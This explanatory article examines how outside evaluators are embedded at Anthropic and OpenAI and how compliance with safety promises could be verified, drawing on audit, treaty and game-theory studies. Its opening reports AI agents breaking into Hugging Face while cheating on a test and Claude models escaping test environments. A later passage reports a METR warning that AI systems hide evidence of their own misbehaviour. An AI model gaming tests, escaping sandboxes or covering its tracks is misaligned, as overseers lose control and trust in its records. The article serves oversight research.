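In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outsiders work with their internal records, models and staff. No law required this, but it followed a summer of bad news for both companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

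The companies call these outsiders embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with nearly as much access as an employee. Their ability to tell whether the company kept a promise depends on the work the company has let them do.

### Testing, checking and observing

Testing a model means giving it tasks and recording what it does. Checking compliance means comparing what a company did with what its own policy required. Observing means staying while the work goes on, with enough freedom to investigate anything odd.

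| Task | Main evidence | A promise it can verify | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model's answers and actions | The model refuses 99 per cent of a fixed set of dangerous requests | Whether the company ran the tests its policy required |
| Checking compliance | Contracts, logs, minutes and test results | A named officer approved the test results before each release | Records that the company held back |
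| Observing work | Live systems, meetings and conversations with staff | The company monitors all internal use of unreleased models | Anything that happens where the observer is not looking |

Outsiders have the most experience with testing. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and outside teams use their own methods. Their tests of GPT-5 included deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. But each test has a limited scope. In September 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 for its ability to speed up AI research. METR's summary did not cover whether the model's behaviour follows its intended goals.

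Outsiders can also test a company's safeguards. In a study METR published in October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A compliance check might have confirmed that OpenAI had a monitoring system without revealing any of those weaknesses.

Compliance checks are rarer, though METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come fairly close. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge what had been withheld from the public. METR (2026) concluded that a later report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. These reviews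 assess whether a company's account of its risks is convincing, but not whether the company took every step its safety framework required.

### The arrangements of autumn 2026

Anthropic moved first on embedded evaluators, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in an essay of 12 September. Six days later it named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will evaluate Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

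On 15 October, Anthropic announced fuller terms for METR's access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on risk. It withholds model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will try to share this when the stakes justify it.

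Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access. METR is in this tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish.

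OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning of a model that tried. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and has preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs in the later stages of training (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

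The table compares the main terms. A dash marks a term that press accounts of the agreements do not give.

| Evaluator and company | Staff and duration | Access | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Like that of internal risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | None; METR uses its own funds | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly |
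| SecureBio at Anthropic | — | Enough to review one chapter of a risk report | — | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Investment planned over five years | More limited than METR's | Anthropic pays | More limited rights than METR's |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, code, data and records; approved staff | — | Two reports, with confidential material redacted |
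| METR at OpenAI | — | Versions of the model and records from one training run | None; METR does not accept payment | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | — | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | — | Findings, after redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | Model internals during training | — | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's four-month evaluation at OpenAI had no announced starting date, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. The reported terms are also unclear about termination. A company that could end an evaluation the day after a bad finding would have strong leverage over the evaluators. A contract could reduce that leverage by requiring notice and by letting evaluators publish their findings so far and the reason the work stopped.

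The tasks OpenAI listed for its four assessors do not include checking whether the company followed its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. METR has a broader role at Anthropic, where it may publish on the company's practices as well as on risks and incidents. That right is still weaker than a duty to check whether the company kept each promise in its safety framework.

Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the company in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, because large banks have teams of resident examiners and long experience of the process.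 Krell sells security services, but he is right that the volume of material is a problem. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell far short of this promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

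Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's researchers must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This stops gossip from appearing as fact, and Apollo may at least say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

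Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, criticises OpenAI in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) for offering each assessor different terms and keeping the final say over much of what they examine. The article also cites a footnote in which OpenAI itself called METR's assessment "less expansive" than what METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

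OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was sharing some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing safety claims. That is a sensible way to run a first trial, but access chosen for a particular job is narrower than an employee's.

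Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of assessors, but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord, under which the company had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, and did not mention the pledge.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has broken the pledge, because "employee-like access" came with no deadline and no outsider to judge it. OpenAI calls the November agreements a first phase, so it can say that fuller access is still to come. It is also unclear which kind of employee Altman meant, since a salesperson and a safety researcher can open very different files. Anthropic's terms for METR are easier to check because they compare a METR evaluator's access with that of an Anthropic risk assessor. An inspector could list the differences between their system permissions.

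The dispute sharpened because OpenAI had fired three safety employees in October. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

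Korbak knows how OpenAI deals with evaluators, but he has a grievance against it. The dismissals do not prove what he says about its motives. The November terms are better evidence that OpenAI is offering less than Altman promised. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could still affect the assessments. Employees who suspect they could be fired for talking to outsiders will say less, even when the contract allows them to speak.

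### Who decides what the public reads

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express, quoted two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only when the evaluator was new to it. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

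The companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has to keep each company's secrets from the other. METR (2026) explains that only the researchers on an evaluation can see what an unreleased model produces, and that everyone else at METR knows the model by an animal codename. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

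These precautions are necessary. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Redaction can leave readers of a risk report with an inaccurate picture, as a METR review published in November shows. METR analysed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

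Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up too. He said this project was separate from the embedded evaluators, but the same conflict will arise there, because the facts that explain a risk are often facts a competitor would want.

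Redaction is tolerable when evaluators can say that something is missing and how that affects their conclusions. METR can do this at Anthropic, and Apollo can at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence for a conclusion because it is confidential, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. If the evidence is removed, readers may see only the conclusion and have to trust Apollo.

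### The dispute over independence

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to AI companies. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories asked companies to meet five conditions.

- Evaluators must be independent. AI companies may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
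- A company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should serve only a few purposes, such as security and privacy, and the process should have a time limit.
- Companies may not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive such a conclusion.
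- Evaluators should have the access of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories included employees of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, who signed in a personal capacity. Their organisations stand to gain from stronger rights for evaluators, but they would also lose business with any company that refused the conditions.

Accenture does poorly on the first condition. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture's evaluators could damage a valuable relationship by publishing harsh findings. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly, which the letter would allow if the fee did not depend on the findings. Anthropic says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

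David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It does accept free access to models for its evaluations and research. In August, it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.

That reply covers direct payment but not friendships, future jobs or donors who own shares in Anthropic. METR's record is better evidence in its favour. Twice in 2026 it publicly faulted Anthropic's risk reports, and the November review appeared shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public. Readers still cannot know what a more hostile reviewer would have found. METR could answer more of the criticism by publishing its large donors' stakes in AI companies and keeping staff with close personal ties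 to Anthropic off its Anthropic team.

OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. Mowshowitz took the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives but thought its task looked much like contract work for OpenAI. If OpenAI's engineers are the main readers of Goodfire's findings, the work may well make the models safer, but outsiders will learn less about whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

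Anthropic and OpenAI choose all these evaluators themselves, whatever ties the evaluators have to the companies. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, as do the government institutes that test models.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat had the same problem with pollution audits. Industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative over two years with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team remeasured a random sample of the same emissions, and in the second year these auditors earned more if their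 readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to wrongly report a plant as compliant.

Plants with the new auditors also responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. That makes it unlikely that the old system had simply attracted dishonest people.

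The researchers changed several things at once, so the effect of each is unknown. The regulator could punish a plant that an honest audit exposed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that auditors report more truthfully when the audited company neither picks nor pays them, but weaker evidence that honest audits would change a company's conduct if there were no penalty.

AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a body outside their control could draw an evaluator at random from an approved list for each review. The list would be short, because few organisations can do the work, and the draw would have to exclude those with business ties to the company under review. Having a second team repeat the review would work best for logs and contracts. Two competent teams should agree on how many people could open a file of model weights, but they might disagree in good faith about whether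 a model was trying to deceive them.

### How many records to read

An auditor cannot read every record in a large AI company, but a random sample can be enough to detect violations. Suppose a company promises that staff will use unreleased models only under monitoring, and 2 per cent of its usage records show a violation. Each randomly chosen record has a 98 per cent chance of being clean, so the chance that 50 such records are all clean is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. The auditor therefore has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, which rises to about 95 per cent with 150 records.

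An auditor who reads 150 records and finds no violations can be fairly confident that less than about 2 per cent of the records contain one. But if only one record in 1,000 contains a violation, a sample of 150 has a 14 per cent chance of including it, and the auditor would need to read about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent. When a single breach could be a disaster, such as letting a dangerous model out, a clean sample of 150 is weak evidence that the company has kept its promise.

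The calculation also assumes that the auditor draws from all the records. Suppose the company has 10,000 records, of which 200 show violations, and it withholds 150 of those 200. Violations then make up about 0.5 per cent of what remains, and a sample of 150 has just over a 50 per cent chance of including at least one. If the company withholds all 200, the auditor will find no violations even after reading every record provided.

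An auditor therefore needs a way to check that the set of records is complete. The system could number each record as it creates it, so that a deletion leaves a gap. The auditor could also start from evidence kept elsewhere, for example by taking 50 incidents that employees mentioned in messages or interviews and looking for each one in the official log. This makes OpenAI's restrictions on Slack and staff contact more serious than they first appear, because they cut assessors off from some of the best places to learn about records that nobody has shown them.

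Computing use offers another check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could register what its chips have been doing and show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. An AI company could do something similar. If its bills show 10 million chip-hours and its project records account for 9.4 million, it should explain the other 600,000. Scher and Thiergart wrote mainly about agreements between governments, and they warn that many of the technical tools need years of research. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and can verify a wide range of claims.

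Records may also be missing without any manager knowing. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any other critical security system. An auditor who takes records from a log that an AI agent can edit should first find out who or what has changed it.

### Reviewing compliance with a safety framework

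In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent party assess whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They compare options, from minimal to comprehensive, for who should do the review, what evidence to use and how much to publish. They accept that such reviews cost money and could leak sensitive information, but think methods from other industries would reduce these problems. Anthropic had already promised, in its May 2025 framework, a third-party review of its main procedural commitments about once a year.

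How much a reviewer checks should depend on the commitment. A developer may release only a dozen models a year, so a reviewer can look at the safety approval for every one. Sampling is more useful for access logs and monitoring alerts, which can run to millions of entries. A reviewer also needs the version of the framework that was in force when each decision was made, because otherwise the company could rewrite a rule after breaking it and then pass the review.

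Embedded evaluators and annual reviewers could help each other. After months inside a company, an evaluator knows which systems hold the real records and which employees to ask, but may have grown friendly with the staff. An annual reviewer chosen at random would be less likely to have those friendships, and could use the evaluator's notes to check whether the company had supplied everything.

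## What can follow a shortfall when no one is liable

Suppose the company that promised to hire an auditor by 31 March reports that it has not, and an outside reviewer agrees. No court can fine it, but others can still respond. The table lists seven responses, roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | Who acts | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Published explanation | The company | Why it missed the date |
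| Corrective plan | The company, and a reviewer who can reject the plan | Which steps remain and when each is due |
| Help | Other companies, government institutes or a common fund | Whether the company is unable or unwilling to perform |
| Public criticism | Reviewers, journalists, campaigners and rivals | The exact promise and good evidence of the shortfall |
| Loss of membership or business | Industry associations, customers and investors | How serious the shortfall is and whether other companies do better |
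| Matching withdrawal | Rivals that made the same promise | Whether the shortfall is real and likely to continue |
| New regulation | Legislators and regulators | How many companies fall short, and what harm could result |

The first three make up a facilitative procedure, which is used to find the cause of a shortfall and a remedy, without punishment. In the auditor case, the company and its chosen auditor had not agreed on access to unreleased models. A useful plan would list the disputed terms and give a date for settling each one, because nobody could tell when a plan to "continue negotiations" had failed.

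A company that has already signed a contract with an auditor could help one that hasn't by sharing the clauses that give the auditor access. The offer would also be an easy test of the other company's good faith, because a company that wants an auditor will probably use the clauses, while one that is stalling will find fault with them.

Handl writes in *Compliance Control Mechanisms and International Environmental Obligations* that treaty drafters like facilitative procedures because holding a government legally responsible is slow and confrontational. These procedures aim to bring the government back into compliance instead of settling blame for the past.

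The other four responses can harm the company that fell short. An industry association can suspend a member if its rules allow, though it may hesitate to lose a large company's fees. Customers can buy elsewhere if a competitor offers something similar.

Rivals can also stop keeping their own promises, which requires no institution. But Handl warns that suspending an environmental treaty because one party has broken it might be counterproductive. Safety testing has the same problem. If one company stops testing its models and a second stops in response, the public faces untested models from two companies instead of one. Responding in kind makes more sense for promises that mainly benefit other companies. For example, a company could stop sharing information about security flaws with a rival that shares nothing, and continue sharing it with everyone else.

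After a shortfall, the whole industry may face new regulation. European car makers, for example, faced binding limits on carbon dioxide after their voluntary agreement fell short. A new law also burdens companies that kept their commitments, so each company may rely on the others to prevent it.

### Russia and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol was the first environmental treaty with a facilitative procedure. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, studied how the procedure worked from 1990 to the end of 1995. A standing committee of ten members considers problems that governments raise about themselves or one another. It can question a government, publish a report and recommend a response. The full meeting of the parties makes the decision, and during those years it never departed substantially from the committee's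 advice.

The committee dealt first with missing data, and in 1993 it invited nine countries that had persistently failed to report to explain themselves. Six came, and five countries either brought their data or sent it shortly before the meeting. Only two of the nine needed another invitation the next year. A set date and some embarrassment seem to have helped when a country could comply fairly easily. Mauritania needed more pressure, and it reported almost immediately after the parties threatened to cut off its money from the treaty's fund for developing countries.

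Russia was a harder case because it made and used large amounts of ozone-depleting substances, and replacing them would be expensive. The committee had repeatedly asked Russia for baseline figures, or even estimates, and received none. Russia warned the committee that it would soon break the limits but did not ask for advice.

In 1995 Russia appealed to the full meeting on behalf of itself, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, and the meeting sent the case to the committee. Russia wanted the treaty's requirements adapted to its circumstances. The committee replied that it had neither the authority nor the wish to do that.

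The committee had no money to offer. But the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, would pay for Russia to switch to other chemicals only if the committee approved Russia's plan for returning to compliance. The committee refused to approve the plan without the missing data, and Russia then supplied all of it. The committee was to review Russia's progress regularly after that.

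Russia's annual consumption fell from a peak of about 70,000 tonnes in 1990 to under 10,000 tonnes in 1998. The collapse of Soviet industry probably explains part of the fall, so the case is better evidence that conditions on funding can produce data than that they can cut consumption. Russia produced the figures only when its funding depended on them. Victor found that publicity alone did not significantly change any government's behaviour in the reporting cases, and concluded that the "soft" approach worked better because it had a "hard" edge.

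Much of the committee's routine would suit a voluntary AI scheme. A small group could invite a company to explain a shortfall by a fixed date, judge the company's plan and publish a report. It could also let companies report their own problems before a deadline passes. Environmental treaties also contain elaborate procedures for settling disputes, but Victor found that governments had never used them, despite many breaches.

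The Montreal Protocol's stronger measures are harder to copy. The treaty is binding, and its parties can restrict trade with countries that stay outside it, whereas AI companies that agreed to boycott a rival might break competition law. Withholding money is more promising, because the Global Environment Facility was not formally part of the treaty and relied on the committee's judgement. An investor or a government buying AI services could likewise withhold new investment or contracts until a reviewer had approved the company's plan. This would put less pressure on Google or Microsoft than it put on Russia, since both companies have plenty of other income.

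In its early years, the Montreal committee pursued missing data but paid little attention to whether the data it received was accurate. The campaign group EIA's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) says that unexpected emissions of the ozone-depleting gas CFC-11 later exposed weaknesses in the treaty's institutions. A committee that helps AI companies correct reported shortfalls would likewise do nothing about hidden ones.

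### The Paris compliance committee

The Paris Agreement has a committee of twelve experts which, unlike the Kyoto committee, cannot penalise a government for missing its target, or even for failing to set one. It can help a government find technical assistance or money. The committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and some commentators call it a "help desk". Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as a compromise between governments that wanted sanctions and governments that wanted no compliance procedure.

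The committee can "facilitate implementation" of any part of the agreement, but governments now seem to agree that it can "promote compliance" only with the mandatory parts. It can therefore pursue a country for failing to submit a report, but not for missing its target.

The Montreal committee could not impose penalties either. The main difference is that a funder had made its money conditional on that committee's approval, while the Paris committee has no comparable way to put pressure on a rich country. The governments that designed the Paris committee hoped that identifying a failure would be enough to prompt action.

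AI companies would probably find the Paris model easier to accept. It would work best for a company that wants to keep its promise and needs advice, which fits a small developer better than the signatories of the 2026 White House Accord.

### An experiment on pledge and review

People who know that others will judge them may try harder even without a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested this on 195 students in groups of five. Each student received five black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep each chip or give it to the group. Every chip given paid €0.05 to each member.

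If a group gave 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Each chip above 50 cut the chance of this loss by 2 percentage points, to zero at 100 chips, and so saved each member €0.40 on average. With the €0.05 payment added, a red chip brought €0.45 to each member and €2.25 to the group, but it cost the giver €1. Each student was therefore better off keeping the red chips, even though the group gained if everyone gave them.

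The students chose a group target, announced individual pledges and then gave chips in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges bound them. One set of groups had no review. In the others, members graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the two rounds of giving or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Review mostly changed what the students said they would do. Groups reviewed after the pledges or at the end proposed targets about 13 chips higher than groups without review did. Students pledged more under all three review timings, although some of these differences were only weakly significant. But they did not give significantly more when review came after the pledges or between the rounds.

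Students gave the most when they knew they would receive grades at the end. These groups gave 19 per cent more on average than those without review, which cut the chance of the €20 loss from 84 to 62 per cent. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine (P = 0.112), so the evidence is suggestive at best. With about ten groups for each timing, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

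The students did care about broken promises. At the end, those who had pledged more received worse grades than those who had pledged less and given the same amount. They also responded to one another's giving. Barrett and Dannenberg counted students who gave five chips or fewer in the first round as free riders. The 11 most successful groups had one free rider in total, while the six least successful averaged 1.66 per group. Students who had been willing to cooperate then gave less in the second round, a small-scale version of matching withdrawal.

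AI companies might respond more strongly to review than the students did, because the students played for real only once and a bad grade could not drive away a future partner. But every student could see exactly what the others had given, and outsiders rarely know that much about an AI company.

### Public reactions to broken climate promises

Criticism can also work through people who have power over the party that broke its promise, such as voters when that party is a government. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz asked American adults to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut its emissions by 25 per cent.

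The main experiment, in 2018, had 2,884 participants. Each read one of three randomly assigned outcomes: the government had then passed no new laws, passed laws that would cut emissions by 5 per cent, or passed laws that would deliver the full 25 per cent. Half also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself. The table shows the percentage who approved of what the government had done.

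| Government action | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut of 5 per cent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut of 25 per cent | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, approval of a government that delivered a fifth of its promise was only 9 percentage points lower than approval of one that delivered all of it. Criticism lowered approval of the government that delivered a fifth by 22 points. If other countries criticised only broken promises, a government would therefore gain about 30 points by keeping its promise in full instead of delivering a fifth. Criticism made little difference to approval of a government that did nothing, because hardly anyone approved of it anyway.

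An AI company that has done part of what it promised may therefore have the most to lose from a clear public finding. Most companies fell into this group on the White House scorecard described earlier. But a company that hired an auditor for only one of its ten models could still announce that it "now has independent audits", and readers would have to compare the announcement with the original promise to see the problem.

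An apology undid much of the damage. In a follow-up with 1,160 participants, a government that had made the 5 per cent cut lost only 8 points after criticism if it said its critics were right and promised to do more. If it told other countries not to meddle, it lost 16 points. Tingley and Tomz did not test how often a government could apologise before people stopped believing it. A reviewer should ask for a new deadline along with the apology, so that a second failure is as easy to see as the first.

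The experiments measured what people thought after reading a short, clear account of an imaginary case. Many real voters would never hear about the criticism. The findings apply even less to an AI company, because its users do not vote on its managers and may like its product even if they disapprove of its conduct.

### A model of safety commitments in an AI race

A company's rivals may have stronger reasons than its customers to watch it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of teams racing to build a dominant AI product. In every round, each team works either safely, which costs money and moves it forward at speed 1, or unsafely, which avoids that cost and is faster (speed 1.5 in the main example).

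The two teams share a small income in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they tie. A team that works unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Before the race, the teams can agree to work safely, but the agreement takes effect only if both accept, and a team that refuses may work unsafely without punishment. Each team follows one of five strategies.

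- Accept the agreement and keep it, but never punish a cheat.
- Accept it, keep it and punish a rival that breaks it.
- Accept it and then work unsafely.
- Refuse it and work unsafely.
- Refuse it but work safely anyway.

Teams using the first two strategies work unsafely if the rival refuses the agreement. Over time, teams tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. Either the rival or an outside institution can punish a team that cheats by slowing it down, but a rival that does so also loses some speed.

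The model's payoff formulas show what happens if breaking the agreement carries no penalty. The table gives a team's average payoff per round, using the paper's main values and a 60 per cent chance of disaster. It leaves out the small deduction both teams take for making the agreement.

| | Rival keeps the agreement | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Team keeps the agreement | 51 | 0.6 |
| Team breaks it | 61 | 31 |

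A team earns more by cheating whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both kept their word than if both cheated. Cheats could therefore spread among teams that trust one another, and a rival would learn very little from a team's signature.

A strong enough penalty can stop a cheat from winning the race. In one of the paper's examples, punishment slows the cheat from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5 and the honest team that punishes it from 1 to 0.7, so the honest team wins. But Han and colleagues find that some cheats can survive when punishing slows a team as much as it slows the cheat.

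The incentive to cheat also depends on the danger. With a 70 per cent chance of disaster and no penalty, a team earns 51 by keeping its word to an honest rival and about 46 by cheating. But if it expects the rival to cheat, it earns about 23 by cheating too and only 0.6 by working safely. Reciprocity could then sustain the agreement without any penalty, provided each team could see what the other was doing. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that information.

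Han and his co-authors argue that voluntary agreements are better than punishing all unsafe work, because some risks are worth taking. In their main example, unsafe work is better for the teams as a group when the chance of disaster is below about 33 per cent. Above about 78 per cent, teams tend to choose safety without any agreement. An agreement with penalties is most useful between those levels.

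These thresholds are a poor guide to policy because the model counts only the teams' own earnings. In the model, a disaster takes away the reckless team's winnings but harms nobody else. A real disaster could injure people who never used the product, and counting that harm would make safety worthwhile at much lower levels of risk. Rivals in the model can also see every breach and slow down the offender, which real AI companies usually cannot do.

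In the paper's proposal, parties enter agreements voluntarily but face a penalty for breaking them. The penalty need not be legal, and the paper suggests damaging a cheat's public reputation as one possibility.

### When reputation is not enough

A company that depends on its reputation may seem to need no other penalty for a shortfall. Its expected loss is roughly the chance that customers learn of the shortfall, multiplied by the share of customers who would then leave and by the total profit from all customers. As an invented example, suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and customers bring in $200 million of profit. The table shows the company's expected loss from dropping the safeguard.

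| Situation | Chance that customers learn | Share who would then leave | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is hard to see | 20% | 5% | $2 million |
| A reviewer publishes shortfalls | 80% | 5% | $8 million |
| A reviewer publishes them, but all rivals fall short too | 80% | 0.5% | $0.8 million |

In the first situation, the company saves money by dropping the safeguard. This is realistic for many AI promises, because someone who uses a chatbot to write letters can judge the letters but not whether an employee could steal the model. A published review can make reputation matter, as in the second row, but only if customers care about the result. If thieves used a stolen model to attack a hospital, most of the company's customers would not be among the victims, so even a well-informed customer might prefer the cheaper or more capable product.

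When every rival falls short, better information does little to help customers, because they have no better alternative. The reviewers for the July 2026 safety index found weakened commitments at four leading developers. A customer who objected and switched from one of the four to another would still have been buying from a company that had weakened its commitments.

Criticism may also carry less weight when every company has fallen short. Tingley and Tomz cite an argument by political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson that publicising violations can make them seem normal. Tingley and Tomz also suggest that critics may be less convincing if they have broken their own promises, though their experiments did not test this. An AI company has little to gain by drawing attention to a rival's missed deadline if it missed the same one.

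Employees and investors can add to the pressure, and employees may know about shortfalls that customers never see. But like customers, they have fewer attractive alternatives if the whole industry has lowered its standards. The threat of regulation can still work when customers have no choice, because legislators can act without finding a better company first. They would need to know how many companies fell short and why, which is a good reason for a reviewer to publish industry-wide results alongside each company's own.

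## What voluntary industrial schemes have achieved

Companies in other industries made voluntary promises about pollution and safety long before AI companies did, and researchers have measured the results of a few of these schemes. The schemes differed in who checked the members. In Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, companies at first assessed themselves and later had to bring in outside auditors. Factories that adopt ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, usually have outside audits from the start. European car makers and the European Commission jointly reported a single number each year.

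### Responsible Care

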